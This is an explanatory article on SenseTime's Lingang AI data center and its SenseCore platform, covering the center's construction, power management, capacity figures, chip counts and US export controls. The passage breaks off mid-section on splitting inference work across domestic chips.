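# SenseTime's Lingang AI Data Center and the SenseCore Platform

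## The Lingang center and its place in SenseCore

The Lingang center is an artificial intelligence (AI) data center that the Chinese company SenseTime built in the Lingang Special Area, a development zone on the southeastern edge of Shanghai. It opened on 24 January 2022. The center is one site within SenseCore, a much larger system that includes SenseTime's computing sites in several cities, the software that runs them, and the model tools and services that the company sells on top of them. SenseTime often gives figures for both the center and SenseCore in the same announcement, so it is easy to mistake a SenseCore total for a Lingang figure.

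An AI data center differs from an ordinary one mainly in its processors. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw images, but it also suits AI, because training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Large models need far more than one GPU, so operators connect thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single task. A cluster's speed is usually measured in petaflops (P in many Chinese sources). One petaflops is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second, and a thousand petaflops make one exaflops. SenseTime designed the Lingang center for 3,740 petaflops, which is the sum of the chips' theoretical top speeds, not a measured speed.

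### SenseTime and its owners

SenseTime started in computer vision, software that recognizes faces, objects and scenes in pictures and video. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded it with Xu Li, now its chief executive, and others. According to its listing prospectus, they incorporated it on 15 October 2014, and it has head offices in Shanghai and Hong Kong. By 2021 it was the largest AI company in Asia by revenue, according to DBS's stockbroker report *AI for good, SenseTime for Better* (2023).

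Generative AI has since overtaken computer vision, SenseTime's original business. It accounted for 72.4% of the company's 2025 revenue of RMB 5.01 billion, compared with 21.6% for computer vision, according to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*. SenseTime lost RMB 1.78 billion that year. It made its first profit in the first half of 2026, earning RMB 617 million under international accounting rules, although by its own adjusted measure it still lost RMB 386 million.

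SenseTime can fairly be called private only in the sense that no state body appears among its biggest shareholders. In January 2023 DBS listed those as the Japanese investor SoftBank with 18.0%, SenseTalent Management with 14.9% and the Chinese internet company Alibaba with 8.8%. SenseTime's shares have traded in Hong Kong since 30 December 2021, after a short delay over US sanctions. Yicai Global named several state-linked buyers among the cornerstone investors, who commit to a share offering in advance, including the China State-owned Enterprise Mixed Ownership Reform Fund and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Equity Investment Fund. The China Internet Investment Fund, a state fund under the country's internet regulator, holds what press reports call a golden share, a stake that can carry special rights.

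### Why SenseTime built its own center

SenseTime was already running supercomputing centers in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Singapore when it began work at Lingang. Sheng Shiwei, a managing director at the company, explained why it decided to build another center in *SenseTime eyes explosive GAI growth*, an April 2024 article from the Shanghai Municipal Government. Sheng said that a few years earlier, only companies like SenseTime needed to train large models, and it could not find large-scale interconnected computing power on the market.

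Interconnection matters because GPUs training one large model have to exchange results constantly, and a slow link between any two holds up the rest. A company that rents a thousand separate GPUs may still be unable to train such a model on them.

Sheng was speaking after the generative AI boom had made the investment look far-sighted. SenseTime's prospectus of December 2021 had instead presented SenseCore mainly as a way to mass-produce AI models cheaply, which for a vision company meant a great many specialized ones. The two explanations are compatible, but only Sheng's, which concerns the size of a single model rather than the cost of making many, depends on a very large cluster. By the opening in January 2022, the company was making both arguments, and advertised the site as able to train base models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

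### Construction, cost and size

Sheng dates the heavy spending to 2018 and puts it at billions of yuan a year for SenseCore as a whole. Work at Lingang began on 7 July 2020, at a ceremony for key industrial projects in Shanghai's free trade zone. SenseTime planned to start operating the center by the end of 2021 (SenseTime, 2020). According to *SenseTime begins construction of supercomputing center* (He, 2020), a vice-director of Shanghai's economy and informatization commission called the groundbreaking an important task in the city's infrastructure plan.

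The builders finished the main structure in December 2020, after 168 days. This was a record for the area, according to the Lin-gang Special Area authority's announcement, *SenseTime launches supercomputing center in Lin-gang*. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Shanghai news outlet Shine, reported that the finished facility measures 130,000 square meters and has 5,000 server racks.

The Lingang center cost RMB 5.6 billion, or about $885 million at the time. In 2022 the local authority described this as the total investment, but the city government's 2024 article attributes it to the first phase. Neither source splits the sum between buildings and chips, so it does not show how much the computing equipment cost.

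The Lingang center opened in January 2022, according to SenseTime's results for 2021. The company's opening announcement is dated 24 January (SenseTime, 2022). In its prospectus of December 2021, SenseTime was still "investing in the construction" of the center. *Computing-Power-Electricity Synergy*, the company's account of a seminar held in October 2025, wrongly dates the start of operation to 2020, the year construction began.

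The second phase was "in the planning stage" in April 2024, according to a Shanghai Municipal Government article, and no start of construction has been publicly reported since. The same article reports that the center's computing power had more than doubled in two years. This growth presumably came from more or newer chips in the existing buildings.

In 2024 SenseTime turned to expanding by running computing capacity that other parties own, which ties up less of its money, according to *AI 2.0 领军，“1+X”聚焦生成式 AI* (华泰研究, 2025), a report from the broker Huatai. Much of the newer activity is away from Lingang. SenseTime signed a memorandum in June 2026 for a large data center in Hong Kong (SenseTime, 2026), and by December it had completed the first phase of a center in Yancheng, north of Shanghai, according to *商汤大装置落子江苏盐城 探索“X-AI城市模式”建设* (宋, 2026).

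In July 2026 SenseTime and the company Guoxin Shusuan agreed to make the Lingang center the Yangtze Delta node of a test site for China's national computing network, according to 钟 (2026), in *商汤大装置携手国信数算共建算力网试验场，加速全国一体化算力工程落地*. The network is meant to let operators schedule work across computing centers in different regions and with different owners.

### One training job, three layers

At the opening, SenseTime described SenseCore as three layers: computing infrastructure at the bottom, a deep learning platform in the middle, and models on top. The Lingang center belongs to the bottom layer, alongside the 23 clusters SenseTime already had elsewhere.

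Suppose a manufacturer wants a model that spots scratches on metal parts. Its engineers first upload photographs of parts with and without scratches. The platform sorts the data by security level, encrypts it and keeps the customer's computing resources separate from everyone else's. If people appear in the pictures, the platform also removes personal details, a step SenseTime calls desensitization.

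Next, a scheduler finds free GPUs in the infrastructure layer and reserves a group of them for the job. Scheduling is harder when a site has several kinds of chip, since the same job runs at different speeds on each. The deep learning framework then translates a description of the model into operations the chips can carry out. SenseTime wrote its own framework, SenseParrots. In a common arrangement, each GPU gets a share of the photographs, calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce its errors, and exchanges the result with the other GPUs. All of them apply the combined change and start on the next batch. This repeats many thousands of times, and the system saves copies of the model along the way so that a server failure does not erase days of work.

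The finished model joins the top layer. The manufacturer can use it over the internet or install it in the factory. The next customer with a similar problem can adapt an existing model, which takes much less computing than building one from scratch. SenseTime counted nearly one million model research and development tasks across the whole SenseCore platform in 2025.

In 2021 SenseCore was mostly an in-house tool. SenseTime's researchers used it to build models and applications, which customers then bought. The shift to selling the platform itself took about a year. When the Lingang center opened, SenseTime was already promising "AI-as-a-Service". On 2 September 2022, SenseTime (2022) announced four new platforms at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, including one for AI cloud computing. The SenseCore AI Cloud debuted at a developer conference in Lingang in February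 2023, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *AI facilities debut at global AI conference in Lin-gang*.

The company's description of the layers has moved in the same direction. 凤凰网科技's *商汤大装置公布AI基础设施新进展* (2026) reports that Yang Fan, the co-founder who heads the SenseCore business, now lists them as computing, platform and services. The list no longer includes models, and its top layer is now the services that outside customers pay for.

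### Managing the electricity

Electricity is part of the cost of the computing that SenseTime sells. The company's operating costs for AI data centers, which it includes in cost of sales, rose from RMB 124.7 million in 2024 to RMB 328.6 million in 2025. These figures cover the whole company and include more than electricity.

The best indication of Lingang's own electricity consumption is a forecast from when the center opened. The local authority expected it to use about 10% less electricity than the average Chinese data center, saving 45 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. If both numbers come from the same estimate, the center would use about 405 million kWh a year, an average draw of about 46 megawatts. Consumption may well be higher today because the center's computing power has grown since.

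In July 2025 SenseTime added a system that plans the site's electricity use and computing together. It built the system with the energy software company DaMao AI and the investment arm of the battery maker CATL. According to SenseTime's *SenseCore Jointly Launches "Computing-Power-Electricity Synergy Platform" to Build Green AI Data Center* (2025), the software forecasts demand at 15-minute intervals and updates its decisions every 5 minutes. The forecasts draw on each server's energy characteristics, past patterns of use and the rule that supply and demand must balance. The system can then fit computing work to the electricity available or adjust the supply to suit the computing.

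The battery is the main tool on the supply side. By late 2025 the site had 36 megawatt-hours of storage. Caixin Global (2026) gives the station's power as 18 megawatts, so it can run at full power for two hours. Electricity in Shanghai can cost 4.6 times as much at peak times as at the cheapest times, so the software charges the battery when power is cheap and draws on it when power is expensive. One full cycle a day would move about 13 million kWh a year out of the expensive hours. Using the battery when demand is highest also lets SenseTime avoid surcharges for peak capacity.

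A newer version of the software was running at Lingang by July 2026. It tracks consumption from the whole campus down to individual computing jobs and forecasts computing load with 96% accuracy, according to 智东西's *商汤大装置发布算电协同Agent，单位电力成本Token产出提升80%* (2026), a trade press report with company figures. A year earlier, SenseTime reported 88% accuracy in forecasting energy demand, a slightly different quantity.

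The savings reported over the years also measure different things:

| When | Reported by | Saving | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Lin-gang Special Area | 45 million kWh a year | Estimate at opening |
| July 2025 | SenseTime | 3 million kWh a year | Company figure |
| Annual report for 2025 | SenseTime | 7% of electricity costs; over 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide | Company estimate |
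| July 2026 | 智东西 | Average power price 10% below other local data centers; 80% more tokens per unit of electricity cost | Company figures |

Only the first two rows are about using less electricity, and 3 million kWh is under 1% of the consumption estimated above. The 7% refers to money. A battery changes when the site buys electricity but does not reduce consumption, since it loses a little energy each time it charges and discharges. The 80% is the least informative of the four figures, because a center can get more tokens (the small units of text or image data that a model reads or produces) per yuan through cheaper power, faster software, better chips or a smaller model.

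SenseTime also reports a PUE below 1.28. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment, so cooling and other overheads use less than 28 kWh for every 100 kWh of computing. That is respectable, though a seawater-cooled underwater data center off the same coast has a PUE of 1.15, according to Caixin Global. PUE doesn't measure where the electricity comes from, and SenseTime said in its report for 2025 that only 5.7% of the energy it uses is renewable.

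### The 5A ratings

SenseTime often introduces Lingang as China's first "5A" computing center. Two different certificates lie behind the phrase, and a third belongs to something else.

The center received the first rating in September 2024. Shanghai's science and technology commission describes it as a certification of computing performance. SenseTime has said that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology granted it. The later ratings come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under that ministry, and SenseTime may have meant CAICT when it named the ministry.

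The second 5A certification is for coordinating computing with electricity. CAICT granted it in September 2026, and Lingang was the first computing center to pass, according to 证券时报's *商汤临港AIDC平台获算电协同5A认证*. SenseTime now advertises the pair as "dual 5A". CAICT had separately tested the scheduling software that June on 16 items in four areas: answering operators' queries, forecasting load and power use, analyzing electricity volumes and prices, and managing the battery. 东方财富网's *业界首个！商汤大装置算电协同Agent平台通过信通院能力测试* (2026) lists these areas but gives no scores.

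The remaining 5A rating, from January 2026, is for the SenseCore cloud platform. According to SenseTime's *SenseCore Awarded Industry’s First 5A Native AI Cloud Platform Certification*, CAICT and a telecommunications laboratory assessed how the platform operates, schedules and monitors computing power. The rating applies to the cloud software, regardless of which site it runs on.

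## What the claimed petaflops mean

SenseTime's petaflops figures usually describe either the Lingang center's planned capacity or SenseCore's total operating capacity across all its locations. A single training run can use only a small part of either.

### The opening figure

When the Lingang center opened in January 2022, SenseTime gave its "designed computing capacity" as 3.74 exaflops, or 3,740 petaflops. SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2021* calls the same number a designed peak. The figure describes a plan, so it does not show how many chips were running on opening day.

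The opening announcement also leaves out the numerical precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to multiply, so the same chip has several rated speeds. Nvidia rates its A100, a leading AI chip when SenseTime was building the center, at 19.5 teraflops (trillion operations per second) for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 teraflops for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The 16-bit rating doubles to 624 teraflops if the chip can skip certain zeros in the data, but most training jobs can't use this feature. Engineers call the 312 figure "dense" because it assumes no skipping.

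Reaching 3,740 petaflops would take about 12,000 A100s at 312 teraflops each (3,740 ÷ 0.312 ≈ 11,987). This figure illustrates the scale and is not a count of the chips SenseTime installed. It would be about 6,000 using the A100's zero-skipping rating and about 192,000 using its 32-bit rating.

The 32-bit reading is implausible because it implies more than three times as many GPUs as SenseTime counted on its whole platform two and a half years later. The best guess is 16-bit (FP16), which SenseTime uses when it states a precision. It labeled the platform total FP16 in March 2026, and uses the same label for the 500 petaflops planned for the first phase of its center in Qianhai, Shenzhen.

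Some evidence suggests that the Lingang center took more than a year to fill up. According to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang powers Shanghai's push to become computing hub*, the whole Lingang area had 3 exaflops of computing capacity in early 2023, less than the 3.74 exaflops designed for SenseTime's center alone. The area's figure is rounded and may have been counted differently, but it is hard to reconcile with a full site.

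### The site's shrinking share of the platform

SenseTime said the new center would bring its total to over 4,910 petaflops. That figure adds the 3,740 designed for Lingang to the 1,170 that the company's 23 existing clusters had at the end of 2021, so it combines existing and planned capacity. Fourteen months later, the total was still only about 5,000, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023*.

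Growth then sped up. In 2024 SenseTime expected to reach 25,000 petaflops by the end of that year, but it did not get there until August 2025, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025*.

| Date | SenseCore total (petaflops) | Lingang center (petaflops) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 1,170 in 23 clusters | Not yet open | SenseTime |
| January 2022 | 4,910, including Lingang's design figure | 3,740, designed | SenseTime |
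| April 2024 | 12,000 | 8,100 | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| August 2025 | About 25,000 | "10,000P-scale" (October) | SenseTime; SenseTime |
| March 2026 | 40,400 | Not given | SenseTime |
| August 2026 | 48,000 | Not given | SenseTime |

Lingang made up about three quarters of the total at its opening, two thirds in April 2024 and roughly 40% in late 2025. If it still has about 10,000 petaflops, its share is now close to a fifth.

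The phrase "10,000P-scale" gives only an order of magnitude. It is consistent with the peak of 9,400 petaflops that the broker 华泰研究 gave for the center in January 2025. SenseTime reported in August 2025 that Lingang's second phase was "progressing as planned" but gave no capacity for it. The best available figure for the site is therefore a year-old one of around 10,000 petaflops.

Some reports attribute the whole SenseCore platform's computing power to the Lingang center alone. In November 2023, AASTOCKS's *商湯-W(00020.HK)AIDC算力至年底料提升至11,000P* credited the center with 30,000 GPUs and 6,000 petaflops, but SenseTime's own filing gives those numbers for SenseCore as a whole. SenseTime added to the confusion in a 2024 press release, which said that "the scale of AIDC" had grown to 20,000 petaflops. AIDC, short for AI data center, is part of the Lingang center's name, but the figure was again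 for the whole platform.

### Faster chips as well as more of them

In 2023 and 2024 SenseTime published GPU counts alongside its totals. They show how much of the growth came from adding GPUs and how much from faster ones. The count was 45,000 in SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* and 54,000 in SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2024* (2024). Dividing each total by the number of GPUs gives an average rated speed:

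| Date | SenseCore total (petaflops) | GPUs | Average per GPU (teraflops) | Source for total and count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 5,000 | 27,000 | 185 | SenseTime |
| August 2023 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 200 | SenseTime |
| March 2024 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 267 | SenseTime |
| August 2024 | Over 20,000 | 54,000 | 370 | SenseTime |

Over these 17 months the number of GPUs doubled and the claimed total petaflops quadrupled, so the claimed average per GPU doubled. In 2023 that average was well below an A100's 312 teraflops, which suggests that SenseTime was still running many older chips.

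In the last step in the table, SenseTime added 9,000 GPUs and about 8,000 petaflops. That is nearly 900 teraflops per additional GPU, which is surprisingly high, almost three times the rating of an A100. SenseTime may have added newer chips, replaced old GPUs with new ones (which raises the total petaflops without raising the GPU count), or changed how it adds up ratings.

The later totals don't include GPU counts. At the August 2024 average performance per GPU, 48,000 petaflops would take about 130,000 GPUs. The actual number is lower if the average GPU has become faster since then.

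### Capacity that SenseTime manages but does not own

SenseTime owns the Lingang center, but not everything in the SenseCore total. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, the company combines "proprietary ownership", as at Lingang, with an operating model in which it works with China's three big telecom operators, asset management platforms and local partners in more than ten cities. Under that model, SenseTime supplies operating expertise, helps move software onto the machines and manages customer resources.

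SenseTime describes the total loosely. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives 48,000 petaflops as the scale "under our operation". A press release on the same results calls it "total deployed computing power", which a reader could easily take to mean machines SenseTime bought.

SenseTime's spending suggests that it did not buy most of the computing capacity it added in 2024. Its capital expenditure, which includes land use rights and intangible assets as well as equipment, fell from RMB 1.52 billion to RMB 1.13 billion that year, according to its *2025 Annual Results Presentation* (2026). SenseCore's total capacity grew by about 11,000 petaflops between March 2024 and March 2025. The Lingang center cost about RMB 1.5 million per designed petaflops, buildings included. At that price, 11,000 petaflops would have cost over RMB 16 billion, about 14 times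 SenseTime's capital expenditure for 2024. Computing has become cheaper since 2022, but probably not by that much.

SenseTime's capital expenditure tripled to RMB 3.49 billion in 2025, so it may have bought a larger part of that year's growth in computing capacity itself, but its petaflops total does not separate owned from managed capacity. For the same reason, adding up different companies' totals risks double counting, because a telecom operator could include the GPUs that SenseTime manages for it.

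### Why the total is not one machine

A GPU in Shanghai exchanges training results much more slowly with one in Chongqing than with one in the next rack. Even inside one company's data center, the number of GPUs that a single job can practically use can be far below the total.

Before the Lingang center opened, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) analyzed the job logs of four clusters at Helios, another SenseTime data center, in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*. The clusters had 802 servers with 6,416 GPUs, all from two older Nvidia generations. Between April and September 2020 they ran 3.36 million jobs, of which 1.58 million used GPUs.

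The average GPU job used 3.72 GPUs. More than half of the GPU jobs in each cluster used just one, and many of those were short tests or debugging runs. Fewer than 10% of the jobs used eight or more GPUs, but those jobs took up around 60% of the GPU time.

The largest job requested 2,048 GPUs, just under a third of the 6,416. It could not have been much larger, because the biggest of the four clusters had 2,112. Servers training a model together communicated over InfiniBand, a fast network, and SenseTime did not let a job span separate InfiniBand networks because the slower connection between them would have reduced training speed.

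Hu and colleagues also measured utilization, which they defined as the share of GPUs running a job. Over the day it ranged from 65% to 90%, with a dip of 5 to 8% at night. Some GPUs sat idle while jobs waited in a queue, because SenseTime had divided the clusters into 105 sections and reserved each for one group of staff.

Utilization in this sense doesn't measure how much computation each GPU does. Engineers measure that with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the model's computation uses. The Helios study counts a GPU as fully utilized even if it spends half its time waiting for data.

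SenseTime has since built much larger clusters. In March 2024 it reported connecting up to 10,000 GPUs with 90% "acceleration efficiency". This term normally compares a cluster's speed with the speed that perfect scaling would give, not with the chips' rated speed. If 10,000 GPUs are 9,000 times as fast as one, the efficiency is 90%.

If all 10,000 GPUs in such a cluster were A100s, their combined peak would be 3,120 petaflops, about a quarter of the 12,000 that SenseCore had at the time. At an assumed MFU of 40%, one run using all of them would get about 1,250 petaflops of useful computing, or about a tenth of the platform's total.

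SenseCore's total computing power can grow without its clusters getting bigger. The total has quadrupled since March 2024, but a cluster of 10,000 chips is still a milestone for SenseTime, at least with Chinese-made chips. In August 2025 the company reported a month of stable operation with about 5,000 Chinese chips of different makes. In July 2026 it planned to build five clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese chips each within two years, according to Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026).

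The total petaflops figure is a better guide to how many users SenseTime can serve with finished models. One user's request doesn't depend on another's, so the company can send requests to data centers in different cities.

### How large is it by today's standards?

China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, according to National Data Administration figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线 in *拿下近半市场，中国AI新云的国产异构之路* (2026). SenseCore's 48 exaflops would be about 2% of that, but the two figures may not be comparable because the report doesn't state the numerical precision used for the national figure.

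The national total had grown by 177% in a year. SenseCore's grew by about 92% between August 2025 and August 2026, so its share of that total probably fell from around 3%. SenseCore's total has also grown more slowly than the world's, at about 1.9-fold a year since March 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

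Much of China's computing capacity is idle. In 2025, customers used only 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion available chip-hours, about 37%. SenseTime's Helios clusters were busier than that even at their quietest in 2020. A company's share of installed petaflops can therefore differ considerably from its share of the computing people use.

The Lin-gang Special Area Administration counts eight major computing centers in the area, with a combined capacity of more than 40 exaflops. At about 10 exaflops, SenseTime's center would have up to a quarter of that capacity, and about 8% of the 120 exaflops that Shanghai had at the end of 2025.

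The claims about the center's rank date mostly from its first two years. At the opening, SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, said it had the strongest designed peak computing power in China, according to Lin-gang Special Area. SenseTime was more careful in its announcement, saying it expected the center to become "one of Asia's largest" AI data centers. Xinmin Evening News (July 2023) called it the largest single-node AI computing center in operation in Asia. "Single-node" here means one site rather than a network of several.

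These claims may have been true at the time, although they rest on peak figures that operators calculate in different ways. The stronger ones are out of date. Global Times reported that the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon unveiled a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in July 2026. That is almost twice SenseCore's total GPU count when SenseTime last published one, though the comparison ignores differences in chip speed.

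Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, also appears to be much larger than Lingang. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and public documents, estimates that the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing equipment. The electricity forecast from Lingang's opening implies an average of about 46 megawatts for the whole site. Lingang's power use has probably grown since then, and average use is lower than maximum capacity, but neither easily explains a sixfold gap.

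Even Horinger is small by world standards. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Lingang may not remain the largest site in SenseTime's network. The company is planning a center with Hong Kong Science Park that has a target of 40,000 petaflops by 2030, about four times Lingang's last reported capacity.

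## Chips under US export controls

SenseTime's expansion depends on which chips it can buy. The US Commerce Department restricts its access to them through a blacklist entry for one of its subsidiaries and export rules for all buyers in China. Two other US lists include SenseTime companies, but they don't cover chip sales.

| Measure | Date | Who it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | October 2019 | Beijing SenseTime, a subsidiary, by the company's reading | Sales of US-controlled goods, software and technology without a license |
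| NS-CMIC List (Treasury) | December 2021 | SenseTime Group Limited, another subsidiary | Trading in its securities by US persons |
| Chip rules (Commerce) | October 2022, tightened October 2023 | All buyers in China | Sales of advanced AI chips without a license |
| Section 1260H list (Defense) | January 2025 | SenseTime Group Inc., the parent company | The Pentagon's own purchasing |

### The Entity List

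The Commerce Department put "Sense Time" on its Entity List on 9 October 2019, along with seven other Chinese companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked all 28 to human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. SenseTime (2019) said it was "deeply disappointed" and that it obeyed the law wherever it operated. It had also told The New York Times that it knew of no use of its technology to profile Uyghurs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021).

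A supplier needs a license to sell a company on the US Entity List anything covered by US export rules. These rules cover US-made goods, foreign goods with more than a small share of controlled US content, and some foreign goods that depend on US technology. Officials review applications case by case for a few products, such as gear that protects against chemical agents, and apply a presumption of denial to everything else, including GPUs.

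In 2020 the department reworded the entry, adding the name Beijing Sensetime Technology Development and keeping "SenseTime" as an alias. SenseTime concluded that only the Beijing subsidiary was on the list. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* said that the new wording seemed to add company units without lifting the overall blacklisting, and that the department's intention was unclear. A Commerce spokesperson later told Axios about "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List", which is consistent with the company's reading but doesn't confirm it.

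### One listed subsidiary in a large group

SenseTime's law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, advised that suppliers could keep selling US-controlled items to group companies other than Beijing SenseTime. SenseTime explained in its August 2021 draft prospectus that this applies only if the items never reach Beijing SenseTime, directly or through a sister company, and Beijing SenseTime is not their buyer, recipient or end user.

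Those conditions are easy to check for a crate of servers, but harder to check for a computing platform that staff across the group share. If a Shanghai subsidiary owns the GPUs and an engineer in Beijing trains a model on them over the network, it is debatable whether the Beijing company has become an end user. SenseTime evidently saw such a risk, because it was introducing procedures to keep Beijing SenseTime's staff away from software and technology under US export controls.

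It is also unclear how much of the business belongs to the Beijing company. SenseTime's listing documents give its main subsidiaries in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing the same one-line description, selling software and related services. Axios found that Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents the group considered important to its business. The copyright notice on SenseTime's website also changed from Beijing SenseTime to Shanghai SenseTime between July 2021 and the day the company filed the draft prospectus.

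The data centers are at least formally separate from the Beijing unit. In January 2024, SenseTime announced contracts that gave its subsidiary Shanghai SenseTime Digital control of a company set up to operate AI data centers in China (SenseTime, 2024). The contracts were a response to China's limits on foreign ownership rather than to US sanctions.

By mid-2021, the US Entity List designation had done little visible damage to SenseTime. Some suppliers had stopped selling it certain items, including a network switch, desktop computers and design software, but SenseTime said these made up an insignificant share of its purchasing costs. It did not mention losing access to GPUs.

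SenseTime was less reassuring in the *Risk Factors* chapter of its final prospectus, where it warned that its compliance measures might fail, that suppliers might scrutinize it more closely, and that it might not find substitutes of similar quality and cost. If the US added more subsidiaries or the whole group to the list, the company expected "significant interruptions" to its business. It wanted to get Beijing SenseTime removed, but that requires a unanimous vote of the US agencies on the committee that manages the list.

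### The investment and Pentagon lists

The Treasury Department added SenseTime Group Limited to the NS-CMIC List on 10 December 2021. *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (Lau, 2021) reports that the Treasury alleged SenseTime's technology enabled serious human rights abuses in Xinjiang. SenseTime rejected the allegation and postponed its $768 million share sale.

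The legal effect was narrow because the list bars US persons from trading a named company's public securities, and SenseTime Group Limited has none, since its parent owns all of its shares. According to *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), SenseTime's lawyers concluded that US persons could still buy the parent's shares and that the group's operations were unaffected. SenseTime still excluded US investors from the offering because the rules might change.

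Since January 2025, the Pentagon has included SenseTime's parent company on its Section 1260H list of companies it considers linked to China's military. The list limits what the Pentagon itself may buy, so it doesn't stop a chipmaker from selling to SenseTime.

### Chip rules for all of China

The Commerce Department's October 2022 chip rules apply to every buyer in China, so an advanced GPU needs a license whether it goes to SenseTime's Beijing company or its Shanghai one. Since then, it has mattered less which subsidiary places an order.

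The 2022 rules restricted chips that met thresholds for both processing speed and data transfer to other chips. The speed threshold was 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a speed score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections, which it could sell in China without a license.

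In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its test for chip-to-chip connection speed, which brought Nvidia's A800 and H800 under control as well. The new rules also apply to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, so SenseTime can't avoid the license requirement by sending restricted chips to its sites in Tokyo or Singapore.

US policy has since partly loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which is much faster than the A100, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. It isn't publicly known whether SenseTime has bought any. In October 2026 the outlet 数智前线 still described high-end chips as restricted and scarce in China.

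### What is known about Lingang's chips

There is no known public inventory of the chips at Lingang. SenseTime's filings have given GPU counts only for the whole platform, starting with more than 20,000 in mid-2021, and they don't name the makers. The draft prospectus identifies server suppliers only by letter.

The center opened nine months before the first chip rules, so under the interpretation of SenseTime's lawyers, the company's other subsidiaries could still buy A100s freely while equipping it. SenseTime had also used Nvidia GPUs at its earlier Helios data center. Many of Lingang's first chips therefore probably came from Nvidia, but no document confirms this.

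One possible explanation for the jump in SenseCore's average chip speed in 2024 is that SenseTime or its partners had bought newer Nvidia chips, such as the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The H800 has a 16-bit rating of up to about 990 teraflops, close to the nearly 900 per additional GPU calculated from SenseTime's totals.

On 8 March 2023, Eleanor Olcott, Qianer Liu and Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were evading US chip controls. The newspaper's sources said SenseTime had used intermediaries to buy banned components from the US, according to Techzine's summary of the article, *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards. The Commerce Department told the newspaper that it investigates possible violations but doesn't comment on specific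 allegations.

The accusation rests on unnamed sources, and the published summaries omit which components SenseTime bought, how many, when, and for which site. These details affect whether a purchase was legal. Before October 2022, an unlisted SenseTime subsidiary could lawfully have bought an A100 for its own use if the company's lawyers were right, but afterwards the same purchase needed a license. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* also presents the claim about SenseTime as an accusation. The reporting is therefore evidence that SenseTime had indirect ways of buying hardware, but not that Lingang contains illegally obtained chips.

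### The move to domestic chips

SenseTime began testing Chinese-made chips around 2018, before any of these measures. Xuan Shanming, the chief technology officer of SenseCore, told 数智前线 that the company has kept investing in nearly all the main domestic chips since then. It may buy only a few of each type, but it wants to know each type's strengths and weaknesses. By October 2026 it had adapted its software to more than 20 types.

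Domestic chips made up 41% of the roughly four million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to the research firm IDC. The main difficulty in using them is software. Developers write most models for foreign chips, and moving a model to a different chip can mean rewriting its basic operations. Tuning it well can take a team of dozens, and much of the work has to be repeated for each new combination of model, chip and use.

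Training one model on several makers' chips adds another difficulty, because the chips normally have to wait for each other after every step. If half the chips are twice as fast as the others and every chip gets an equal share of the data, the fast ones spend half their time waiting. Engineers can reduce this waste by giving faster chips more data, but they also have to get chips with different software and connections to exchange results quickly.

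In August 2025 SenseTime reported that a cluster of about 5,000 domestic chips of different types had run stably for as long as a month. It said that utilization was about 80% and that the cluster trained models about 95% as efficiently as one with only one type of chip. SenseTime didn't name the site, so these figures may not apply to Lingang.

The 95% figure means that training on mixed chips was only about 5% slower than training on a single type. SenseTime didn't say which single-type cluster it used for comparison. If that cluster also consisted of domestic chips, the result doesn't show how they compare with Nvidia's. SenseTime didn't define utilization either. The 80% figure is probably the average share of chips in use, about 4,000 of the 5,000, because 80% of theoretical speed would be extraordinarily high for a training job.

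A month of stable operation is impressive because one faulty machine can hold up the whole cluster. Chen Xi, who runs the SenseCore platform, said the hardest cases are machines that slow down without reporting an error. SenseTime's software looks for them in network traffic and detailed monitoring data. When it finds a fault, it swaps in a spare machine and restarts the job.

### Splitting the work of answering a prompt

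SenseTime has found a use for domestic chips that doesn't require them to match the best GPUs at everything. A large language model answers a prompt in two stages, which need different things from a chip:

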